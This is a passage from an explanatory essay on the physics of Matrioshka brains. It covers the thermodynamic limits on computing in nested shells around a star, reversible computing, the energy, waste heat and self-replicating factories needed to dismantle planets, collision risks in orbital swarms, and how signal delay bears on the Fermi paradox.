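The last column of the table shows a much bigger exception, which Wright allows. The two shells together extract 1.53 times the star's luminosity as work. This is physically possible because the outer shell's engines reuse energy that has already run the inner shell's processors.

At the Landauer limit, the extra work yields no extra computing, because the inner shell uses its share of the work at more than three times the energy per bit. If an operation instead takes the same energy at every temperature, computing is proportional to work, and the inner shell adds 61 percent with less than 1 percent of the outer shell's area. Wright's set of five shells, from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin, would extract about 3.6 times the star's luminosity, and an infinite number spread over the same range would extract 5.4 times. Bradbury's design makes sense for computers whose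 energy per operation doesn't depend on temperature.

Wright describes the exception as computation "well above the Landauer limit", but it takes more than wastefulness. If an operation costs a thousand times kT ln 2 in every shell, the thousand divides out and the inner shell is useless again. The cost has to stop falling as the machine gets colder. (The paper's conclusions word the exception as computation "below the Landauer limit", which must refer to its efficiency.)

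*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) puts the heat from today's computers at orders of magnitude above the minimum, and the astrobiologists Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, put an average digital system at millions of times that minimum. An ordinary chip loses energy mainly by charging and discharging its wires and transistors, and this loss depends much more on voltage than on temperature. Cooling lets designers lower the voltage somewhat, so a real machine would fall between the two cases.

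Scharf and Witkowski also provide a limit to compare with the computing power in *Accelerando*. They estimated that a shell at about 290 kelvin using one solar luminosity could do at most 10^47 irreversible bit operations a second. They allowed roughly a thousand of these for each floating-point operation (one arithmetic step on 32-bit numbers), which gives a ceiling of 10^44 floating-point operations a second. Their efficiency formula assumes that starlight comes from all directions, which Wright considers wrong for a shell, but here the choice of formula only makes the difference between 93 and 95 percent efficiency. They had raised the possibility of reusing waste heat in colder shells, and they acknowledge that Wright's result calls the reason for doing so into question.

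At one point the novel puts the combined power of the solar system's processors at 10^33 MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^39 instructions per second. If an instruction is about as demanding as a floating-point step, that is 100,000 times below Scharf and Witkowski's ceiling. At this rate, the Sun's full output would allow 3.8 × 10^-13 joules per instruction, or about 130,000 times the Landauer limit for each bit operation. That is perhaps ten to a hundred times more efficient than current machines, which Scharf and Witkowski put at "millions" of times the limit.

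Stross's number is modest because it doesn't require computers anywhere near the limits of physics. With computers that inefficient, the nested shells might add enough computation to be worth building.

### What more mass buys

Near the Landauer limit, the only way to get more erasures from a given star is to make the outermost shell colder, and this takes a great deal of material. The rate is proportional to 1/T, which grows as the square root of the radius, or the fourth root of the area. If mass goes up with area, then

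$$r \propto M^{1/4}$$

Doubling the mass adds about 20 percent to the computing, and doubling the computing takes sixteen times the mass. Likewise, the 1,000-kelvin shell on its own does a quarter of the erasures of the 300-kelvin shell with less than a hundredth of the area.

Wright's 2020 review had already derived the factor of sixteen but drew a somewhat different conclusion. It estimated about 10^47 operations a second for a shell at the Earth's distance and 10^49 for the coldest possible shell, at about 4 kelvin. These figures omit the factor of 4/3, which the 2023 paper corrects. The shell at the Earth's distance therefore reached only 1 percent of the maximum rate, and Wright thought there "might be great profit" in building a larger one.

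Getting that other 99 percent would take a prohibitive amount of material. A shell at the Earth's distance runs at 390 kelvin, and a shell at 4 kelvin would need about 90 million times the area. A shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance has roughly the mass of the Earth, so one of the same thickness at 4 kelvin would have the mass of about 270 Suns, even before allowing for the background radiation that would warm it.

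By 2023 Wright was recommending small, hot structures. For a single plate, the extra light close to the star outweighs every other factor. The best position for computing is less than two stellar radii from the star's centre, where the plate would be hotter than 4,000 kelvin, so in practice it should go as close as the hardware can tolerate. As more plates are added on random orbits, they begin to shade one another, and spreading them outward then allows more computing. The best swarm for computing has a total plate area about twice that of its sphere and catches about 86 percent of the light.

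In *Slysh haloes*, the only detailed reply to Wright so far, Garrett (2026) accepts the scaling laws but disputes the emphasis on mass, arguing that an old civilisation would care more about computation per joule than per kilogram. At 10 kelvin, a joule allows thirty times as many erasures as at 300 kelvin. Far from the star, the surroundings provide the cooling. The best high-temperature superconductors work without refrigeration beyond about 9 AU, and niobium does beyond about 900 AU.

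Garrett proposes using very thin film to reduce the mass required. At 5 grams per square metre, comparable to existing solar-sail material, a swarm running at 12 kelvin on humanity's present power would need a fifth of the mass of Halley's comet. One running on a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would need 8 × 10^22 kilograms, slightly more than the mass of the Kuiper belt of icy bodies beyond Neptune. One running on the Sun's full output would need about 40 percent of Jupiter's mass.

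Cold computing is feasible by these figures, but the same film would perform more erasures per second if it formed a complete shell. At the same thickness, the 8 × 10^22 kilograms would enclose the Sun at 7.5 AU, between Jupiter and Saturn, at a temperature of about 143 kelvin. Each joule would allow only a twelfth as many erasures as at 12 kelvin, but the shell would catch all the Sun's light instead of a ten-thousandth of it, so it would perform about 800 times as many erasures per second.

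A civilisation that lets 99.99 percent of its starlight escape has little reason to save energy. Garrett's case is stronger if the builders have another reason to stay far out, for example because debris is already there and its weak gravity means that lifting material off it takes little energy. It is also stronger around dim red dwarfs, where a complete swarm at 12 kelvin would need only a fifth of the Earth's mass.

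If only computation per joule mattered, it would make sense to save the energy and wait. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed in 2016 that advanced civilisations might be dormant for this reason, until the universe cools and each joule allows more computation. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel replied in 2019, as Garrett recounts, that the present universe is full of systems far from their maximum entropy. A civilisation could transfer its unwanted entropy to those systems now, at least as efficiently as by waiting. This resembles Wei Dai's suggestion, twenty years earlier, that a computer could send its unwanted bits elsewhere for erasure.

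### Computing without erasing

All of these totals count erasures, so a computer that rarely erased anything could do far more with the same energy. This is the aim of *reversible computing*. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can in principle be done using only steps that preserve information.

The standard example is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Because the gate keeps those two inputs, running it a second time restores the original state.

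A reversible program clutters memory because it keeps every intermediate result. It deals with this by copying its answer into blank memory and then running backwards, which returns the scratch space to its initial state without erasing it. Ordinary computers instead throw information away "with great frequency" (Physics Today, 1991).

Wright doubts that this would free a star-sized computer from the entropy budget. Heat and radiation cause errors in any physical machine, and correcting an error means erasing the record of what went wrong. The rate *r* would then limit how many errors the machine could correct each second, but the number of useful operations could be much higher. How much higher would depend on the error rate, which nobody can estimate for hardware that doesn't exist. If error correction took most of the power, the result about nested shells would apply unchanged.

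Reversible machines also have to run slowly to save energy. In the most-studied designs, halving the speed halves the energy lost per operation, so the power drops to a quarter. Sandberg's later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies this to a solid ball cooled only by its surface at 3,600 kelvin. With a proposed logic based on quantum dots, which are tiny traps for single electrons, the ball could have a radius of at most 470 metres at full speed. At 3 percent of full speed, it gives off a thousandth as much heat per cubic metre and could have a radius of 470 kilometres. The larger ball would have a billion times as many parts, so even at the lower speed its total computing would be about thirty million times greater.

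That trade-off explains how Sandberg could take planet-sized computers seriously after Bradbury had declared them obsolete. *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* (Hanson, December 1999) announced Sandberg's review of the physical limits on "very powerful information processing objects", subtitled *Daily Life Among the Jupiter Brains*. One of the review's designs, Zeus, is a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material built mainly from reversible circuits and storage. The later post likewise concludes that any object that large must be reversible or consist mostly of passive memory.

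By the same arithmetic, returns would diminish more slowly for a shell with a fixed power supply if its processors were reversible. With four times as many processors, each running at half speed, the shell would do twice as many operations for the same total power. Computing would grow as the square root of the hardware instead of the fourth root, at least until error correction dominates.

As of 2026, hardware has demonstrated the principle on a small scale. An ordinary chip stores a 1 as electric charge and loses that energy when the bit changes. An *adiabatic* chip raises and lowers its voltages gradually and returns most of the charge to the power supply. A US government advisory group recommended the approach in 1984, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), and about a dozen research programmes have since made test chips. An adiabatic chip takes in as much power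 as a conventional one, so the saving depends on a supply that can recover and reuse the energy with little loss.

Partly reversible circuits don't work well. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for converting conventional circuits into reversible ones, explains that the charge can return to the supply only if the circuit first undoes the computation that put it there. Erasing a bit in such a chip therefore wastes the full switching energy, which is far more than kT ln 2. The conversion also adds wires, leftover outputs and steps to undo earlier work, and it suits repetitive calculations best.

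Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that lost 24 kT per junction, the superconducting equivalent of a switch. That is only about 35 times kT ln 2, though a single logic operation uses several junctions. Such circuits need temperatures of a few kelvin. On Earth the refrigerator uses far more power than the chip, but Garrett's outer swarm would be cold enough to need no refrigerator.

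No one has found a minimum energy loss for a reversible gate, but there is a maximum speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd used their theorem to calculate that the system can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors slows each one but doesn't change the total rate. For one kilogram of matter, with *E* equal to its entire mass-energy of 9 × 10^16 joules, the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

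Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer is about 3,200 times the erasure rate of a shell using all the Sun's light at 300 kelvin. The two limits are compatible because erasing bits uses up energy that the star has to keep replacing, whereas Lloyd's operations only need the energy to be present and don't use it up. Reaching Lloyd's limit would require converting the whole kilogram into a form that does logic, under perfect control and without error. Any machine that falls short of this has errors to erase, so it needs radiators to shed the resulting heat.

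## What it takes to dismantle planets and keep a swarm in orbit

### How much matter the builders need

Catching all the Sun's light would take much less matter than a planet contains. Bradbury estimated the mass of the solar collectors for a complete swarm at about 10^21 kilograms. That is slightly more than the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, and about a seventieth of the Moon's. The asteroid belt contains more than twice as much material. Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the collectors would average 24 grams per square metre, the same as iron foil three thousandths of a millimetre thick.

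Using scarce elements could raise the figure a great deal. Gallium arsenide, one of Bradbury's candidate materials, also makes excellent solar cells. A layer one micrometre thick over the same sphere would contain about 10^20 kilograms of gallium, roughly two hundred times the amount in the Earth's crust. Builders would do better to use iron and silicon, which are plentiful, and accept less efficient collectors.

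Radiators are a bigger problem, because those for Bradbury's 63-kelvin shell would outweigh all the planets combined. The planets therefore don't contain enough material for a builder who wants cold outer shells and as much memory as possible, though collecting only the Sun's power wouldn't require dismantling them.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute allowed far more material for collectors than Bradbury did. They wanted to know how soon humanity could launch probes to every reachable galaxy. They calculated that the launches would take at most six hours of the Sun's output, so most of the work lay in building a swarm to capture it. They assumed that half of Mercury's mass would become reflectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. That gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to half a millimetre of iron and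 about 165 times Bradbury's total. They expected the real reflectors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by stiffer struts.

In a talk on the same subject, Armstrong said that "the conservative assumption is that we can take planets apart", and that the daring one would be super-materials that make this unnecessary. The assumption is conservative about materials, since iron sheet needs no breakthrough, but less so about mining, because removing a whole planet is a much bigger job than removing its outer few kilometres.

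### The energy to take a planet apart

To remove a kilogram from a planet's surface for good takes GM/R joules, where *M* is the planet's mass and *R* its radius. Each later kilogram takes less, because the planet has shrunk. For a ball of uniform density the average is three-fifths of the first value, so the total, the *gravitational binding energy*, is

$$U = \frac{3GM^2}{5R}$$

Real planets are denser in the middle, so the true figures are somewhat higher (about 11 percent higher for the Earth). The last column of the table divides the binding energy by the solar luminosity.

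| Body | Mass (kg) | Binding energy (J) | Average energy per kg | Time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 7.3 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.7 MJ | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^30 | 5.4 MJ | 1.3 hours |
| Mars | 6.4 × 10^23 | 4.9 × 10^30 | 7.6 MJ | 3.5 hours |
| Venus | 4.9 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^32 | 32 MJ | 4.7 days |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^32 | 38 MJ | 6.8 days |
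| Uranus | 8.7 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^34 | 137 MJ | 1 year |
| Neptune | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^34 | 167 MJ | 1.4 years |
| Saturn | 5.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^35 | 391 MJ | 18 years |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^36 | 1,090 MJ | 170 years |

Dyson's figure for Jupiter, 10^37 joules or 800 years of the Sun's output, is about five times higher because he included rearranging the material as well as separating it. Either way, Jupiter is a poor first choice. Removing a kilogram of it takes two hundred times as much energy as removing a kilogram of Mercury, and it is mostly hydrogen and helium, which are no use for making mirrors. Mercury is the usual starting point for these schemes, including the one in *Accelerando*, because it is small, rich in iron and close to the Sun.

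### Mining that pays for more mining

The times in the table assume the builders already have the Sun's full output, which is what they are trying to get. At the start, the power they have captured so far limits how fast they can work. A square kilometre of panels at Mercury's distance from the Sun, converting a third of the sunlight that hits it into useful power, would take about 19 trillion years to supply Mercury's binding energy.

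The way out is to turn the first material into more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg worked this through on five assumptions:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A third of the captured energy survives being concentrated, converted and beamed back to the planet.
- A tenth of that energy propels material into space, for example with electromagnetic launchers called mass drivers. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and refining, or is lost.
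- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning mined material into collectors and placing them in the right orbit takes five years.

The process is fast because each round of collectors powers the building of a much larger one. Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,100 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors supplies 3 gigawatts of useful power, 0.3 gigawatts of which goes into lifting material. Reaching escape velocity takes nine megajoules per kilogram, so the launcher can lift 34 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors, each of which can power as much mining as the first. A handful of such rounds is enough to surround the Sun, which requires about 4 × 10^16 square kilometres of collectors at this distance.

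In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, power rises in five-year steps at first and then smoothly. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the last four years. They argued that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works, because exponential growth allows the planet to be dismantled in a small number of cycles.

The schedule depends more on how quickly factories can turn rock into working collectors than on how efficiently they use energy. In the same model, dismantling would take a little over a century if each collector could lift only a hundredth as much material, but more than two centuries if the delay between mining and finished collectors were fifty years instead of five.

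### The heat problem

The model leaves out waste heat, which does change the result. In the last years of the disassembly, much of the Sun's power arrives at a planet less than 5,000 kilometres across, and any energy that doesn't leave with the launched material turns into heat. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that Mercury would have to be at about 97,000 kelvin to radiate away the Sun's entire output. Tantalum hafnium carbide, one of the most heat-resistant solids known, melts at around 4,000 kelvin, and most of Mercury's rock and iron melts at around 2,000.

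A launch system is therefore limited by the power the planet can radiate at a bearable temperature. The post assumes that lifting material produces as much heat as useful work, which is generous compared with the one-tenth in the original model. The table uses this assumption for Mercury and extends it to two larger planets, ignoring the surface area they lose as they shrink.

| Surface temperature | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter |
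|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 250,000 years | 19 million years |
| 2,000 K | 840 years | 15,000 years | 1.2 million years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 960 years | 73,000 years |

Bigger planets are harder to dismantle because, at a given density, binding energy grows as the fifth power of the radius and surface area only as the square. The one-week figure for dismantling the Earth is an energy budget and gives little indication of how long the work would take.

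More efficient launchers would make dismantling much faster. Superconducting coilguns, which accelerate a projectile with magnetic fields, could in theory waste almost no energy. If only 1 percent of the energy became heat, dismantling the Earth would take about 2,500 years with its surface at 1,000 kelvin. But the receivers for the beamed power, the drills and the refineries also give off heat, so the builders would have to move as much of this equipment as possible off the planet.

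The ground can't store the heat for long. Even if heat equal to the Sun's full output spread evenly through Mercury, the planet would warm by more than 1 kelvin per second and melt within hours. In practice the heat would stay near the surface because rock conducts it slowly.

The post also considers boiling Mercury and collecting the vapour, using mirrors to focus the Sun's full output on the planet until atoms leave at more than escape velocity. But focused sunlight cannot heat anything above the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 kelvin. At that temperature, iron atoms move at about 1.5 kilometres per second on average, which is below Mercury's escape velocity of 4.3 kilometres per second.

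Making the collectors lighter is a better answer. Removing a small fraction *α* of a planet takes about 5*α*/3 of its binding energy. Bradbury's 10^21 kilograms is 0.3 percent of Mercury's mass, or the top four or five kilometres of rock, and lifting it would take half a percent of the binding energy. On the same assumption about waste heat, Mercury could supply that mass in about 67 years at 1,000 kelvin or four years at 2,000.

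Asteroids are even better to dismantle, since they have more surface area relative to their binding energy and are already spread out. They get less sunlight than Mercury, but an existing swarm near the Sun could beam power to them. Either way, the heat limit would allow a swarm to capture all of the Sun's power within a century if the machines can reproduce fast enough. Dismantling all the planets for cold shells and storage would take far longer.

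### Three schedules and the machines behind them

Dyson's estimate of 3,000 years and Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 31 use similar reasoning but different growth rates. Both start from a tiny share of the Sun's power and multiply it by a factor of trillions or more. Dyson assumed ordinary economic growth of 1 percent a year, which doubles an economy about every 70 years. In Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury model, the collecting area doubles roughly every eight months once growth settles down.

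Bradbury thought planets could be dismantled quickly, and Armstrong and Sandberg credit his unpublished analysis of planetary disassembly as the inspiration for theirs. His full project would take far longer because it ended with mining the Sun over some 300 million years, but the brain could run at full power for most of that time.

Doubling every eight months requires factories that build more factories with almost no human labour. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this by assuming that humans will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task they can do. Nature is full of self-replicating machines, such as the acorn, which Armstrong and Sandberg describe as a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. If both assumptions hold, a project's size is no longer an obstacle in itself, given enough time and energy.

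Nobody has shown that a closed industrial system can copy itself from Mercury's rock, including the electronics and precision parts. Living things replicate themselves, but they do it in water, at mild temperatures, with a ready supply of carbon compounds. NASA produced a design for a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980. In the same year, Robert Freitas designed a self-replicating space probe that weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to make a copy, largely because it gathered fuel slowly. A factory on Mercury would have sunlight instead, but existing designs only loosely constrain copying time, the most important number here, with a range from five years to five hundred.

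Companies have begun to plan computing in space, though on a far smaller scale than a Matrioshka brain. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a study of solar-powered satellites carrying its AI chips, with two prototypes due to launch by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The following month, when announcing its purchase of the AI company xAI, SpaceX described launching a million tonnes of satellites a year from Earth, with each tonne supplying 100 kilowatts for computing. It also described factories on the Moon that would use an electromagnetic launcher to add as much as 1,000 terawatts a year. At that rate, building a swarm that matched the Sun's output would take 380 billion years unless the factories multiplied. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, the finished swarm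 would have almost two-thirds of the Earth's mass, about 3,800 times Bradbury's figure for collectors.

### What happens when guidance fails

Dyson answered his critics by saying that the objects would travel on independent orbits. This solved the problem of strength but introduced a risk of collisions. Two objects on different orbits around the Sun can meet at tens of kilometres per second. At 30 kilometres per second, a one-gram fragment hits with the energy of about 100 grams of TNT, so each collision produces many fragments that can destroy other objects. Engineers already worry about such a chain reaction among satellites around the Earth.

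Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated how quickly this would destroy a swarm that nobody was steering. If the orbits point in random directions and fill a shell about as thick as its radius, each object collides after roughly

$$t \approx \frac{P}{2\pi F}$$

where *P* is the time an orbit takes and *F* is the fraction of the star that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance, that is about 58 days. The actual destruction is faster, because the fragments from early collisions cause later ones. In Lacki's simulations of such a swarm, the cascade takes a little over two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) likewise finds that a full swarm on random orbits would destroy itself at once if left alone.

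By the same formula, Bradbury's hot inner shell at 0.155 AU would have its first collisions within about four days, and a shell at 39 AU would have them within about 39 years. Nesting the shells adds another danger because sunlight blows the finest debris outward, so dust from a failure in an inner shell would pass through every shell outside it.

Organising the orbits better gives only limited protection against collisions. Circular orbits of the same size around a star cross one another, as great circles on a globe do, so each ring of objects needs its own distance from the star. Lacki expects builders who want a durable swarm to stack these rings outward and tilt each one slightly more than the last, so that neighbours move in nearly the same direction. The first collisions within and between rings would then be gentle. But most of the shell's volume must stay empty, which crowds the objects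 into the rest.

Lacki also shows that no arrangement of circular orbits can both fill the whole shell and keep relative speeds low. Objects that pass through one place at nearly the same velocity stay close together throughout their orbits. If they are spread out to fill the shell, they cross paths at high speed. A densely filled swarm therefore depends on timing each object to pass through a gap between the others on every orbit.

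### Planets as a hazard

Even well-separated rings don't stay separated. The most important disturbance is often the *Lidov–Kozai effect*, in which the gravity of a planet or companion star slowly turns steeply tilted circular orbits into elongated ones that cross their neighbours. Lacki estimates that Jupiter would destroy an unattended swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun within a few hundred thousand years.

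A heavy swarm's own gravity also disturbs its members' orbits, over a time of roughly the orbital period *P* multiplied by the ratio of the star's mass to the swarm's. That time would be about 3,000 years for Dyson's swarm, with Jupiter's mass at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, and around 500 million years for Bradbury's collectors near Mercury's orbit.

Sunlight can also change the orbits of light collectors. A rotating object is hottest slightly past the point that faces the Sun, and the heat it radiates gives it a small sideways push, called the Yarkovsky effect. The push depends on shape, spin and material, so objects that start on the same orbit drift apart. For thin plates in the inner solar system, Lacki finds that this effect can outweigh the pull of the planets unless the design spreads heat evenly across each plate.

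The safest place near the Sun is probably between 0.04 and 0.2 AU, inside Mercury's orbit, where a slow rotation of orbits predicted by general relativity suppresses the Lidov–Kozai effect. Wright's advice to build small and hot and Bradbury's plan for the innermost shell both point to this region. However, it suits heavy objects better than thin film, and the high orbital speeds there would make any collision cascade especially violent.

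This gives builders a second reason to dismantle planets, which is to remove their gravity. Lacki notes that if a planet's escape velocity is lower than its orbital speed, dismantling it takes less energy than ejecting it from the system. Dismantling the Earth takes the Sun's total output for a week, while ejecting it takes about 80 days of output. Jupiter takes more energy to dismantle than to eject, at 170 years of output against roughly 13. A builder worried only about stability would therefore eject Jupiter, but using its matter would require the extra energy to dismantle it.

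Lacki concludes that a civilisation spreading from star to star might destroy every planetary system to protect its swarms and then lose the swarms anyway. This conclusion assumes that the builders stop maintaining the swarms. For a working computer, the question is how hard that maintenance would be.

### Steering with sunlight

The swarm can steer without using up its material. Rockets eventually run out of propellant, but sunlight pushes a tilted reflector sideways without any. Lacki calculates that an object with a tonne of mass per square metre, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, could change its speed by up to 0.14 kilometres per second every thousand years. Correcting an orbit that has become 1 percent elongated takes a change of about 0.3 kilometres per second. The planets take tens of thousands of years to disturb orbits seriously, so sunlight should be enough to cancel their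 effects. A collector as light as Bradbury's has about one forty-thousandth of the mass per square metre and could make the same correction within weeks. Objects could also catch one another with tethers during near misses and trade momentum.

A swarm with working guidance could last as long as someone repairs it, but the repairs have to be fast. In a full swarm with crossing orbits at the Earth's distance from the Sun, a unit that loses control has an expected 58 days before it hits something, unless its neighbours dodge or a service craft removes it. A fault that disabled guidance across the whole swarm, such as a bad software update, would leave very little time for repairs. Rings that don't cross would allow far longer, which is a good reason to build them even though they waste some space.

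Lacki suggests self-replicating repair machines that turn wreckage into new units. They would lose some material as fine dust and need fresh supplies from asteroids. Over millions of years, they might also evolve to mine the asteroids for themselves and stop repairing the swarm. A Matrioshka brain has an advantage over a relic whose makers have disappeared, because its inhabitants depend on the machinery and so have reason to monitor it.

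### Structures that don't orbit

Colin McInnes, an engineer at the University of Glasgow, has studied in two papers whether a structure could stay in place without orbiting or constant steering. A rigid shell around a single star drifts into the star. In *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, McInnes (2025) showed that a shell can be stable in a two-body system if it surrounds the smaller body and that body has less than a ninth of the total mass. Several nested shells can also be stable under the same condition.

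This doesn't work for a rigid shell around the Sun, because the Sun is by far the heaviest body in its system. By McInnes's figures, a shell at the Earth's distance would also need a material about seven times as strong for its weight as graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon that is among the strongest materials known. A thin shell would tend to buckle long before its material reached its strength limit, though he suggests that built-in sensors and actuators might prevent this.

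The other option is to let sunlight hold a collector up. In *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, McInnes (2026) considers a "Dyson bubble" of reflectors that hover because the pressure of sunlight on them balances the Sun's gravity. Both forces weaken with the square of the distance, so a reflector that can hover at one distance can hover at any other. A perfect mirror facing the Sun would need a mass of 1.53 grams per square metre, a sixteenth that of Bradbury's collectors.

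No force returns such a reflector to its place if it starts to move, and the Sun's finite size adds a small effect that makes its position unstable. But McInnes found that a thick cloud of reflectors can stabilise itself, because they shade one another. A reflector that drifts outward moves into deeper shade, where light pushes it less and it falls back, while one that drifts inward gets more light and rises again.

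The outer reflectors must be lighter because the cloud shades them, leaving less sunlight to hold them up. Where the cloud has blocked 63 percent of the sunlight, a reflector can weigh at most 0.56 grams per square metre, and where it has blocked 86 percent, about 0.2. The model is simplified, and McInnes shows that light scattered within the cloud can upset the balance in some conditions.

Aluminium film can be as light as 0.04 grams per square metre and still reflect, so hovering mirrors are conceivable. Equally light processors, coolant, shielding and radiators are much harder to imagine. A bubble of these mirrors might concentrate light for a Matrioshka brain, but the computers would almost certainly have to orbit.

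## Signal delay and the search for real examples

Computers on separate orbits are far apart, and messages between them cannot travel faster than light. Light takes 8.3 minutes to cover one astronomical unit and, as Wright points out, would take almost an hour to travel once around a circle the size of Earth's orbit. This delay limits how fast a single mind spread across the swarm can think, though it hardly matters to a swarm that only collects power.

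### How size slows a mind

A brain can't make a decision that depends on information from all its parts sooner than a signal can cross it, however fast its processors are. A signal takes something like 10 to 20 milliseconds to cross a human brain. Light covers 3,000 to 6,000 kilometres in that time, so a signal could cross a computer the width of Mercury as quickly as one crosses a human brain. A Jupiter brain, 140,000 kilometres wide, would need about half a second, and the shells of a Matrioshka brain around the Sun would need far longer.

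| Shell temperature | Width | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.31 AU | 2.6 minutes |
| 300 K | 3.4 AU | 28 minutes |
| 100 K | 31 AU | 4.3 hours |
| 63 K | 78 AU | 11 hours |
| 30 K | 344 AU | 2 days |
| 10 K | 3,100 AU | 18 days |

Bradbury's manuscript gives a similar range, from microseconds inside a small processor to hours or days for messages that cross many shells.

Faster processors make the delay feel longer. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, a second would seem like eleven and a half days. A message sent across the 300-kelvin shell would take 54 years of that mind's time each way.

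How much signal delay slows a swarm depends on the work. A swarm that runs billions of separate uploads, or tests billions of designs independently, slows down very little. But if each step of a calculation needs results from the far side of the swarm, most of the processors will spend most of their time waiting.

Bradbury saw this as a choice between more thoughts and faster ones. At the Landauer limit, a shell's computing grows with the square root of its radius, while the delay grows with the radius itself. A shell at 100 kelvin has nine times the radius of one at 300 kelvin, so it can perform three times as many erasures per second, but its signals take nine times as long to cross. The colder brain can therefore do 27 times as much work between one brain-wide exchange and the next. That could suit a mind working on a long proof, but one that has to react quickly to a rival would do better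 with a smaller, hotter shell.

Stross was thinking about this delay more than a year before the first *Accelerando* story appeared. In January 2000 he suggested to the Extropians that a Matrioshka brain could extend down into the surface of a burnt-out star and rebuild it from "muon matter". Muons are about 200 times heavier than electrons, so atoms with muons in place of electrons would be about 200 times smaller, and signals would have much less distance to cover. Such a brain could think faster than one measured in astronomical units, but it would be stuck in a very deep gravity well.

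But muons decay in about two microseconds. A correspondent of Stross's worked out that packing electrons around them tightly enough would prevent this, because the electron each decay produces would have no free state to occupy. This requires a density at least hundreds of times that at the centre of the densest white dwarf. Only neutron stars are that dense, and nobody knows how to build anything there.

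### Minds that will not leave home

*Accelerando* uses the same limit to explain the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle of why humanity has never met aliens or seen any sign of them, though the galaxy is old enough for even slow travellers to have crossed it many times. In the novel, a tiny starship carries sixty-odd uploads to a brown dwarf about three light-years away, where they find a router belonging to an alien communications network. The travellers work out that the minds of an advanced civilisation crowd together where bandwidth is high and will not leave. Sending such a mind through the router would be like squeezing a human mind into a fruit fly, and no slower-than-light ship could carry enough computronium for it.

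The argument is somewhat persuasive. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, so a message to it takes about 80,000 times as long as one across the 300-kelvin shell. A mind used to constant exchange with its neighbours would lose nearly all of that by moving. The argument also doesn't depend on a law against travel. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, calls it unbelievable that many alien societies could all keep up a ban on expansion for billions of years. The novel's explanation is easier to believe because each mind stays for its own reasons.

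The bandwidth argument explains why the largest minds stay at home, but not why nothing else has arrived. As the starship shows, human-sized minds can travel easily, and any civilisation that still has a few of them could send them out. It could also send machines with little or no mind, such as the self-replicating probes that Armstrong and Sandberg considered.

In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković and Bradbury agreed that advanced minds would stay together, but predicted that their civilisations would migrate to the outskirts of the galaxy. They started from the historian Steven Dick's principle that any culture able to improve its intelligence will do so. Each joule allows more computing in a colder place, and the outskirts have less starlight to warm the machines.

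Far enough out, the whole galaxy acts as a single distant light source. The temperature of an object heated only by that source falls as the inverse square root of distance, so computing per joule rises as the square root, until the microwave background sets a floor at 2.7 kelvin. The outskirts also have fewer supernovae. Ćirković and Bradbury counted the scarcity of heavy elements in the gas there as an advantage, because the builders could fuse the hydrogen themselves and keep energy that stars would have wasted. The migration is limited because matter also thins out with distance. Clouds of cold gas closer in, at about 10 kelvin, would be another option, but they break up within about a million years.

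Their own figures suggest that the move would gain very little. They put the energy density of the galaxy's starlight near the Sun at a little under twice that of the microwave background. A large black object that absorbed both, with no star of its own, would settle at about 3.5 kelvin. Moving it to where only the background remains would improve its computing per joule by less than 30 percent. A brain that runs on a star is much warmer than 3.5 kelvin, and its temperature depends on the size of its radiators rather than its place in the galaxy. Replacing a 300-kelvin shell with a 100-kelvin one would triple the computing per joule without a journey of tens of thousands of light-years.

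Ćirković and Bradbury argued that civilisations of this kind would be compact, more like city-states than empires, and would have no reason to send radio messages to planets like ours. They predicted that listening for signals from nearby stars would find nothing, and recommended looking for waste heat, including around the edges of other spiral galaxies. The novel's minds, which stay close to home, should be detectable in the same way, because each brain would give off heat for as long as it ran.

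### What a telescope would see

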